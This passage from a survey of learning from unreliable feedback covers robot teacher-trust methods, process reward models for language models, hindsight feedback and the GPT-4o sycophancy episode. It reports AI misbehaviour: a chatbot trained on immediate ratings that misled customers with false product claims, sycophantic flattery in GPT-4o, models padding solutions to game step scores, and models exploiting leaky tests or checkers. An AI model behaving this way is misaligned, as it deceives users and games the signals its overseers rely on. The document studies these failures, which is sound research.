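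| Teachers | Learned reward starts at zero | Learned reward starts with large random differences |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversing | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversing | 0% | 62.5% |

If the reward function starts with large random differences, it favours some clips before anyone has answered, and teachers who happen to agree with it gain trust. This explains why the majority no longer decides the outcome, but not why the majority tends to lose. Smaller differences, about the size an ordinary neural network would start with, did little harm.

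The researchers then tried all 66 mixtures of reliable, random and reversing teachers in a group of ten. Starting from zero, the method found the correct orientation in about 99% of runs when reliable teachers outnumbered reversing ones. It did little better than chance when the two were equal in number, and it reversed the reward function when reversing teachers outnumbered reliable ones. Random teachers had little effect on this boundary, so the reliable ones don't need to be a majority of the whole group.

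Outside evidence could remove this dependence on numbers, and Hosseini and colleagues suggest it as future work. Even a few trusted comparisons might be enough. If a designer judges five pairs of clips and has a 90% chance of being right about each, the majority favours the correct orientation 99% of the time, as long as the learned reward is otherwise accurate.

### Results on simulated robots

The learning experiments used four simulated control tasks. For comparison, the researchers ran PEBBLE, which treats all preferences as equally reliable, and two methods designed to withstand wrong labels, RIME and MCP. They also trained a learner on the true reward. In the first three tasks, three teachers were reliable and a fourth either reversed every preference or answered at random.

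The reversing teacher did the most damage in Sweep-Into, where a robot arm has to sweep an object into a hole. TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for the learner with the true reward. RIME succeeded roughly half as often as TriTrust-PBRL, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. In Door-Open, TriTrust-PBRL kept a high success rate, while PEBBLE's dropped sharply. In Cheetah-Run, a running task, TriTrust-PBRL earned about 800 in total reward per episode, while RIME, the best of the three rivals, earned at most 570.

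The advantage was smaller when the fourth teacher answered at random. In Sweep-Into, all the methods learned something, and TriTrust-PBRL started more slowly than RIME before overtaking it. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that RIME and MCP judge individual labels and were not designed to identify a teacher who reverses every label. The first comparison therefore favours TriTrust-PBRL.

According to the paper's summary, TriTrust-PBRL beat these rivals on four tasks, but the results include comparisons with them on only three. The fourth task, Walker-Walk, tested different mixtures of five teachers and different amounts of feedback. With two reliable and three random teachers, TriTrust-PBRL earned 263 after 500 comparisons. Replacing one random teacher with a reversing one raised this to 533, because TriTrust-PBRL could use the reversed answers. The gap had closed by 3,000 comparisons.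 Extra feedback didn't bring the same improvement when reversing teachers dominated.

All the teachers were simulated, and each had a single level of reliability for the whole task. The proof about the ambiguity requires teachers to judge some of the same pairs, but in these experiments each teacher judged a separate set.

### Combining several trainers' judgements

Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, describe a method for evaluative feedback. Several trainers say whether an action was the best one, and the method combines their answers into a positive or negative reward for the learner. Like Dagenais and David's method for advice, it divides trust into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. If a new trainer starts with a trust of 0.5, trust in trainer $x$ simplifies to

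$$P_x = \frac{\alpha_x + 1}{\alpha_x + \beta_x + 2}$$

where $\alpha_x$ is the evidence in the trainer's favour and $\beta_x$ is the evidence against them.

Suppose a trainer with a trust of 0.9 approves of an action, and two trainers with a trust of 0.6 disapprove. A simple majority would reject the action. A vote weighted by trust gives approval 0.9 / 2.1, or 43%. Bayes' rule gives it 80%, because one very reliable trainer outweighs two mediocre ones:

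$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6} = 0.8$$

MTIRL averages the last two results, giving the weighted vote a share equal to the trainers' average uncertainty. After 18 units of evidence about each trainer, the uncertainty is 0.1 and the combined probability is 76%, so the learner receives a positive reward. The method's confidence is the difference between 76% and 24%, or about 0.53. MTIRL adds this amount to the evidence for the trainer who approved and to the evidence against the other two.

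Bayes' rule could not start this process alone, because when every trainer has a trust of 0.5, it gives a probability of 50% whatever they say. The vote starts the process by raising the trust of trainers who side with the majority, which is why Guo and colleagues assume that more than half of the trainers do better than chance.

MTIRL also stores all the answers for each state-action pair. When the learner encounters the pair again, the method recalculates the result with its current trust values and asks the trainers again with a probability of one minus its confidence (47% in the example). If trust in a trainer has fallen since they made a mistake, the recalculation can correct the mistake without new feedback.

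Guo and colleagues first tested the combined formula on 1,000 questions, each with two possible answers. They simulated 50 trainers, each of whom answered a tenth of the questions. The formula was almost always more accurate than voting or Bayes' rule alone, although the difference was statistically significant in just over half of the 900 comparisons. Voting did slightly better when all the trainers had the same accuracy and it was below 75%.

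In a grid world with five simulated trainers who were right 70% of the time on average, MTIRL learned a policy that scored about 90% for closeness to the best policy. Learning from a single trainer gave about 70%. A version that asked for feedback after every action used about ten times as much feedback, but did worse when the trainers' average accuracy was between 55% and 90%. In that version, new answers sometimes replaced correct ones, whereas MTIRL combined new answers with those it had stored.

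These simulated trainers made their mistakes independently. Real people may share a misunderstanding, and then the review step fails too. If five trainers with a trust score of 0.8 all make the same mistake, Bayes' rule gives a 99.9% probability that they are right, and the vote gives 100%. MTIRL would almost never request feedback on that action again, and the trust scores of all five would rise.

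*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* extended Policy Shaping to groups of trainers before MTIRL, which Guo and colleagues describe as the first interactive system to combine several trainers' advice. The earlier method estimates each trainer's reliability while combining their feedback. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) develop it further in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They keep the environment reward and use the policy learned from it as a starting estimate of the best action, so they don't rely only on agreement among the trainers to judge them.

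Erskine and colleagues trace the idea of estimating true labels and error rates together to Dawid and Skene (1979). Hosseini and colleagues adapted that approach to Walker-Walk, where it learned more slowly than TriTrust-PBRL and levelled off at about 850, compared with TriTrust-PBRL's 950. Similar methods weight the annotators of language-model data, and *REALM* (2026) reports that this is hardest when there are only two possible answers, as in good-or-bad feedback.

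### Finding one teacher's random errors

With only one teacher, a learner can look for labels that don't fit the rest. *CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) trains a classifier to predict whether an action in a given state deserves praise or criticism. A filter then measures how badly each of the teacher's labels fits the prediction by its loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives that label. If the classifier puts the chance of praise at 90%, praise has a loss of 0.11 and criticism a loss of 2.30.

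The filter keeps the labels with the smallest losses and flips some of those with the largest. In one version of the algorithm, with 30% wrong labels and a flipping rate of 0.6, the filter would keep 70 labels from a batch of 100, flip 18 and discard 12. The kept and flipped labels train both the policy and the classifier. The policy learns through Deep COACH, an existing method that uses feedback in place of a reward.

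The classifier needs some correct labels to begin with. In the pole-balancing task, between 20 and 35 correctly labelled states were usually enough, while a lunar landing task needed 150. With 30% wrong feedback in the pole task, a classifier that stopped training became less accurate as the learner reached new states. When training continued, the proportion of correct labels after filtering eventually rose to about 95%.

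Li and colleagues report that their method can learn with up to 40% wrong feedback. At this level, it did better than unfiltered Deep COACH in all three tasks, but it was unstable in the pole task. In the landing task, its average total stayed below 200, the threshold for a successful landing, though it passed that threshold with 30% wrong feedback. Without flipping, the filtered learner did worse in the landing task than the unfiltered one.

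The filter mainly reduces how much feedback the learner needs. In the pole task with 40% wrong labels, unfiltered Deep COACH eventually learned when the teacher could give unlimited feedback, because the random errors averaged out, but it did not learn when the teacher was limited to 1,000 labels.

Li and colleagues assumed that every label was equally likely to be wrong and that the designer knew the error rate. In *CANOR COACH* (2024), the thesis behind the method, Li tried to estimate that rate by counting contradictions between labels in similar states.

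| True error rate | Estimate from 500 labels | Estimate from 5,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.4% | 14.0% |
| 20% | 14.6% | 23.5% |
| 30% | 21.8% | 32.4% |
| 40% | 28.4% | 38.2% |

In the pole task, the better estimates required five times the entire feedback budget. An underestimate makes the filter keep wrong labels even if the classifier ranks every label perfectly. If 40% of labels are wrong but the estimate is 28.4%, the filter would keep about 72 out of 100 labels, although only 60 are correct.

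Counting contradictions, like LUNAA's consistency score, fails when a teacher repeats the same mistake, as the cup camera does when the arm blocks its view. The classifier would probably learn to predict criticism in those positions, unless its initial correct labels covered them. Li leaves to future work errors that depend on the state or change over time.

Yu and colleagues also developed STEADY, which needs no correct labels and filters numerical ratings from a single teacher. It models the ratings as coming from several distributions, because people use a rating scale inconsistently.

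### Watching how steadily the learner changes

A learner can also look for signs of bad feedback in its own training. *Learning to Trust Experience* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this with an approach called Monitor-Trust-Regulator. In its experiments, the unreliable signal is the environment reward, and there is no teacher.

The monitor tracks how much the policy changes between updates, how consistently it prefers the same action in a state, and how much its uncertainty fluctuates. At regular intervals, a statistical model divides the learner's experiences into a stable and an unstable group. The trust score $w$ is the probability that an experience belongs to the stable group, and it scales the update to the policy's parameters $\theta$:

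$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, w\, \nabla L$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the usual training loss. An experience with a trust score of 0.2 therefore has a fifth of its normal effect. The score can't be negative, so the method never inverts a signal.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and replaced 30% of its rewards with random values. The average total was 854 with the method and 805 without it. The difference is smaller than its standard error, which is about 77 given five runs and the reported spread. The worst result improved more, from 383 to 634. In another test, with random rewards only in certain states, the average total rose from 1,054 to 1,914.

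Trust fell when random values replaced some rewards and recovered when the correct rewards returned. It stayed moderate or high when the researchers added noise that averaged zero. When they reversed every reward for the first 30% of training, trust was low at first but rose after the correct rewards returned.

That third test does not show that the method could detect a reward that stayed reversed, because a consistently wrong signal can also produce steady learning. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained an image-style classifier with ten classes and systematically mislabeled two of them for the first 30% of training. The classifier's uncertainty fell rapidly during that period. Its accuracy later recovered to about 98%, but its uncertainty stayed low, which the researchers call "epistemic lock-in" and interpret as lasting damage from the early labels. However, classifiers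 normally become more certain as they train, so low uncertainty alone is weak evidence of damage.

Zhang and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of corruption they tested. They say the learner's own behaviour may contain no useful information about errors designed by an adversary who adapts to it.

### Which errors can each method detect?

| Method | Random errors | Errors confined to certain states | One consistently wrong teacher | Errors shared by most teachers |
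|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriTrust-PBRL | Yes, if a teacher answers at random throughout | No, because each teacher has one trust value | Yes, and it inverts their answers | No, and it may invert the correct answers |
| MTIRL | Yes | Only if other trainers outvote them | Yes, if most trainers beat chance | No |
| CANDERE-COACH | Yes, with a known error rate and some correct labels | Only if the correct labels cover those states | No, because it assumes fewer than half the labels are wrong | Does not apply to a single teacher |
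| Monitor-Trust-Regulator | Partly, in tests on rewards | Yes, in one test with random rewards in those states | Not tested on teachers, and steady errors may look reliable | Not tested |

Errors confined to certain states are a particular problem for methods with one trust value per teacher. Suppose a person judges a robot arm correctly except near its joint limits, which appear in 10% of the comparisons. The person is right 90% of the time, so TriTrust-PBRL gives them high trust even near the limits. Other teachers can correct the learned reward there only if they have judged similar clips and don't share the misunderstanding.

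If most teachers share the same error, their agreement makes it look more credible. A method then needs evidence that doesn't come from those teachers, such as a correct environment reward or a few independently checked labels.

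## How is feedback checked against outcomes in training language models?

A language model's solution to a maths problem resembles an episode in reinforcement learning. Each step is an action, and the reward depends on whether the final answer matches a known correct one. Developers can therefore compare a judgement of one step with whether the final answer was correct, much as REPaIR compares feedback on one action with the episode's total reward. They can also compare a user's opinion of a chatbot's reply with what later happened to that user.

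These methods resemble the robotics work mostly in structure. The step-scoring method in *Math-Shepherd*, for example, was inspired by Monte Carlo tree search, a planning technique that evaluates a move by trying many ways the game could continue.

### Scoring a step by what follows it

A process reward model is a program that scores each step of a solution. Training one requires many labelled steps, and human labels are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, generated labels automatically. They cut a solution off after a step, had a language model finish it $N$ times and counted how many of the final answers were right. If $K$ of them were right, the step gets one of two labels:

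$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{K}{N}, \qquad y_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } K \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } K = 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pencils, and 20 pencils are broken. A solution begins with "12 × 8 = 96", and six of eight continuations reach the correct answer, 76. The step's soft label is 0.75 and its hard label is 1.

The hard label resembles REPaIR's record because both depend on the best result that followed. But developers can restart a language model from the same step as often as they want, whereas a robot has to return to a state before it can try again from there.

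Wang and colleagues trained a process reward model on the hard labels and used it to reward other models during training. The accuracy of one of these, Mistral-7B, rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH set. Mistral-7B reached 81.8% and 31.3% with a reward model that scored only whole solutions, so scoring the steps added about two percentage points on each set.

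However, the continuations measure whether the model can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is correct. Suppose a solution begins with "12 × 8 = 98", and the model corrects this and reaches the right answer in 10% of continuations. The chance that at least one of eight succeeds is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%, so the wrong step will probably get a hard label of 1. On a very hard problem, a correct step might also lead to the right answer only 10% of the time, and would then get a label of 0 in 43% of cases.

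Two later papers deal with the uncertainty in such small samples. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats the result as a noisy count of successes instead of an exact score. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that a positive label is least reliable when few continuations succeeded. More continuations would only make the estimate of the chance of success more precise, which would not solve the basic problem.

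### Keeping a label only when two judges agree

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared step labels from continuations, a language model acting as a judge, and people. They tested the resulting process reward models on ProcessBench and in a best-of-eight test. In ProcessBench, a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or conclude that there is none. In the best-of-eight test, the process reward model picks one of eight solutions, and the choice is scored only on that solution's final answer.

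| Source of labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench score | Best-of-eight accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two tests rank the sources in opposite orders, so a developer who looked only at final answers would have chosen the model that was worst at finding mistakes. The differences in the last column are small, though, and a majority vote among the eight answers did better than all three, at 66.2%.

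Zhang and colleagues then kept a solution only if the continuations and the language model judge agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A model trained on these solutions did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the continuation labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

For their final models, they filtered three million solutions down to 1.5 million. The smaller model, with seven billion parameters, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, while the much larger judge that helped filter its data scored 61.2. The smaller model also beat the majority vote by 1.4 points in the best-of-eight test.

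Right answers reached by wrong steps remained difficult. ProcessBench contains 521 such solutions. Averaged over its four problem sets, the new model found the error in 53.9% of them, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on human labels and 13.9% for the original Math-Shepherd model. (One of the four sets contains only seven of these solutions but counts as much as the others.)

The filter may be part of the reason. If a model reached the right answer despite a wrong step, some continuations from that step will probably succeed too. The hard label is then 1, which conflicts with the judge's label, so the filter discards the solution. The training data would therefore contain few examples of this kind of mistake.

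Given this conflict, REPaIR would treat the right answer as evidence that the judge's criticism was mistaken, and might turn the criticism into praise. The agreement filter doesn't let either judge overrule the other, but it discards a lot of data.

Agreement filters have since spread beyond maths. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies one to programs that write software tests. It keeps a solution only if the two judges agree on every step, which reduced 165,700 step labels to 69,400. A rule like this favours short solutions. If the judges had an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each step, a three-step solution would be kept 73% of the time and a ten-step solution 35% of the time. *DC-W2S* (2026), on reasoning in biology, instead rates each label by how well several weak judges agree on that step and on similar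 ones.

### When a later step repairs the mistake

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, tried to correct the labels instead of discarding them. A language model checks whether each successful continuation explicitly corrects the step. If it does, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the pencil example, a continuation that changes 98 to 96 and reaches 76 would no longer support "12 × 8 = 98".

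This correction brought the labels closer to human ones. Using a more capable model to write the continuations did not reliably help. Without the correction, labels from a general model with 32 billion parameters matched human labels less well (an F1 score of 0.549, where 1 is perfect) than those from a maths model with 1.5 billion (0.698).

The method then handles correct steps that got a low label because the language model failed later. It trains a process reward model on the corrected labels, replaces any label that differs too much from the reward model's prediction, and trains again. Cheng and colleagues' RIME similarly checks preferences against a model trained on them.

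The score on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 after the first correction and 57.4 after the second. That is well below the 73.5 scored by Zhang and colleagues' model, which was trained on about 12 times as much data. In a best-of-eight test, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 75.9%, but a majority vote without a reward model reached 75.8%.

### Filtering whole solutions

Developers can also use step scores to choose which solutions a model learns from. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls its version the Process Consistency Filter, or PROF. PROF uses feedback on the steps to select among successful solutions, whereas REPaIR uses outcomes to decide which feedback to believe. The paper does not cite REPaIR.

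For each problem, the language model writes more solutions than it needs. PROF separates those with right answers from those with wrong ones. Among the right ones, it drops those with the lowest average step scores. Among the wrong ones, one version of PROF drops solutions at random and another drops those with the highest step scores. PROF also keeps the numbers of right and wrong solutions as equal as possible.

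Ye and colleagues examined 2,000 solutions from a maths model. The language model Claude judged the reasoning flawed in 26.28% of those with correct answers. Dropping the lower-scoring half of the correct-answer solutions removed 65.88% of the flawed ones. Out of every 1,000 correct-answer solutions, the filter would therefore remove about 173 flawed and 327 sound ones. This would reduce the flawed share from 26% to 18% but discard 44% of the sound solutions.

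The table gives average accuracy on five maths tests. In the third column, the researchers added the step scores to the reward.

| Model | Answers only | Step scores in the reward | PROF, random dropping of wrong answers | PROF, ranking both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

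Adding the step scores to the reward lowered accuracy for all three models. In the Qwen experiments, the learner learned to write long, repetitive solutions that raised its average step score, much as the learner in the bin example collects praise by moving an object in and out. The filter avoided this because it did not add the step scores to the reward.

PROF's gains were modest, and with LLaMA one version did worse than training on answers alone. PROF also needs extra computing to write and score the solutions it discards, though it still did better when total computing was equal. In the trained 7B models, 6% of correct test answers had flawed reasoning with PROF, compared with 8% without it. These figures also depend on Claude's judgement.

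Other methods combine step scores with the correctness of the final answer, but give the final answer priority. *HaPRL* (2026) multiplies the step score by 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so good steps get no reward unless the answer is right. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses step scores to rank wrong solutions against each other.

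### When the answer check is wrong

All these methods need a reliable check on the final answer. A maths answer is easy to compare with a reference, but a program may pass its tests and still be wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 cases in which a program earned a reward by passing the training tests but failed a stricter set. An audit confirmed that the code was wrong in 48% of them (uncertainty range 36% to 61%). The other cases could include acceptable programs that the stricter tests rejected by mistake, so a disagreement between two checks doesn't show which is right.

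The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, notes that a model can learn to exploit a systematic error but not a random one. In an experiment from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the correct number. When the researchers made it accept only those on one side of the correct number, it initially accepted fewer wrong answers, but training went worse, apparently because the one-sided errors pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low. As with a misspecified reward, a checker that makes few errors at the start of training can still harm it.

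### Asking for feedback after the consequences

A chatbot's advice often can't be compared with a correct answer, but it may have consequences. Someone who buys a television on a chatbot's recommendation can rate the conversation immediately or wait until they know whether the television has the features they wanted.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that immediate ratings reward a chatbot for raising expectations. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they give feedback. This gives evaluators more information, so they can object to an outcome for reasons that no reward function contains. The method doesn't calculate a trust score or overrule evaluators. The paper cites Everitt and colleagues' work on corrupt rewards, from which REPaIR took its formal model, but doesn't cite REPaIR.

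In the main experiments, a chatbot helped simulated customers choose between three products. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the customers had to ask about them. Utility was 0 for a customer who bought nothing and −1 for one whose purchase lacked a required feature. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,250 when the cheapest suitable product cost $1,000 would get 0.8.

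A larger language model played the customers and supplied 10,000 comparisons for training. When it judged the conversations immediately, a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B learned to please customers while misleading them, for example by falsely claiming that a television had 8K resolution. Ratings reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but average utility was −0.71. When the larger model judged them after simulated outcomes instead, ratings were lower, at 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18.

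The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. When the chatbot's own smaller model predicted the outcomes, utility was still 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating.

The evaluator does have to see far enough ahead. If rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ and the discount factor is $\gamma$, a comparison of two policies based on $N$ steps of hindsight can be wrong by at most

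$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, about 1.1 with 20 steps of hindsight, and less than 0.05 with 50. The main consequence of a single purchase appears quickly, but the effects of medical or career advice may take years to appear.

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots based on Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the chatbots and decided whether to buy. They rated the service immediately and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

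| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so they did not reveal that one chatbot was misleading people. The differences in the other three rows were statistically significant. These results are good evidence that immediate approval can be a poor guide, at least when a chatbot knows facts that the user can't check.

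The participants were carrying out an assigned task, though, and a language model gave the feedback used for training. People who bought nothing received no new information, so they could not find out that they had missed a suitable product. Similarly, a learner that rejects advice cannot find out whether the advice would have helped.

### User ratings and GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

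The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that the model's memory of past conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report a test that isolated the effect of the ratings.

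Before release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But this test relied partly on the same kind of approval as the new reward, so it was likely to share the same bias. The automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

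An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term ratings could catch advice that users come to regret. But these ratings are still opinions, and users who never learn that the advice was bad may remain satisfied with it.

### Do language models learn which partners to trust?

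Language models also receive information from other models and must decide how much to rely on it. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use a partner's track record. Each model saw two partners' answers to five earlier questions, then their answers to a new one. One partner was always right and the other always wrong. The researchers trained small models in this setting, rewarding correct final answers.

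They then switched the partners' roles for the last question, so that the partner with the perfect record was wrong. A model that relied on track records should have done much worse, but when a three-billion-parameter version of Qwen could read the partners' reasoning, its score on maths problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%. The model had apparently learned to compare the current answers and largely ignored the record.

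When both partners were wrong, its accuracy dropped to 48.7%, below the 64.9% the same model scored after training without partners. A Llama model of similar size dropped from 86.5% to 32.4%.

The history, as the paper defines it, contains the partners' earlier answers but not whether they were right, so the models had to judge those answers themselves. This is harder than learning from known results. Ignoring the history was also reasonable when the current reasoning was enough to identify the right answer.

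Zhou and colleagues address this problem by splitting the task in two. The model first writes a profile of each partner from the history alone, then answers the new question using the profiles without the history. Even without extra training, this raised the Qwen model's accuracy on maths problems from 56.7% to 67.6%. The researchers also trained models with a separate reward for naming the reliable partner, but this requires someone to know which partner is reliable.

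Larger models respond to track records when the results are explicit. In addition to their main scenarios, Chu and Huang gave seven models 36 pairs of situations that differed in the evidence about a partner or in the partner's behavior. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed their decision between the two situations whenever they should have, and never when they shouldn't have. But they made the best decision in both situations in only 97.2%, 86.1% and 94.4% of pairs, respectively.

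In one pair, the best choice was to keep the existing contract after a partner succeeded and to switch to one that paid for performance after the partner failed. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after success and a more protective guaranteed contract after failure. They adjusted their trust in the right direction but chose too much protection in both cases. In a separate set of scenarios, giving models the exact probabilities fixed some errors but introduced others, so estimating a partner's reliability is only part of the problem.

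### Preferences without an outcome

Most preference data for language models records only which of two replies someone preferred, usually without a verified answer or any record of what the person did next. Developers therefore often have to judge annotators by their agreement with each other, as TriTrust-PBRL does for robots. Hosseini and colleagues describe one such method, RE-PO, which estimates how reliable each annotator is and how likely each label is to be correct, then gives more weight to labels with higher estimated reliability. Another, RGPO, estimates a consensus from inconsistent feedback and adjusts the size of each training update to match the level of agreement.

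Shared mistakes are a problem here too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that counting language-model judges overstates how much independent evidence they provide. If most human annotators prefer flattering replies, a method of this kind will give less weight to the few who object to them.
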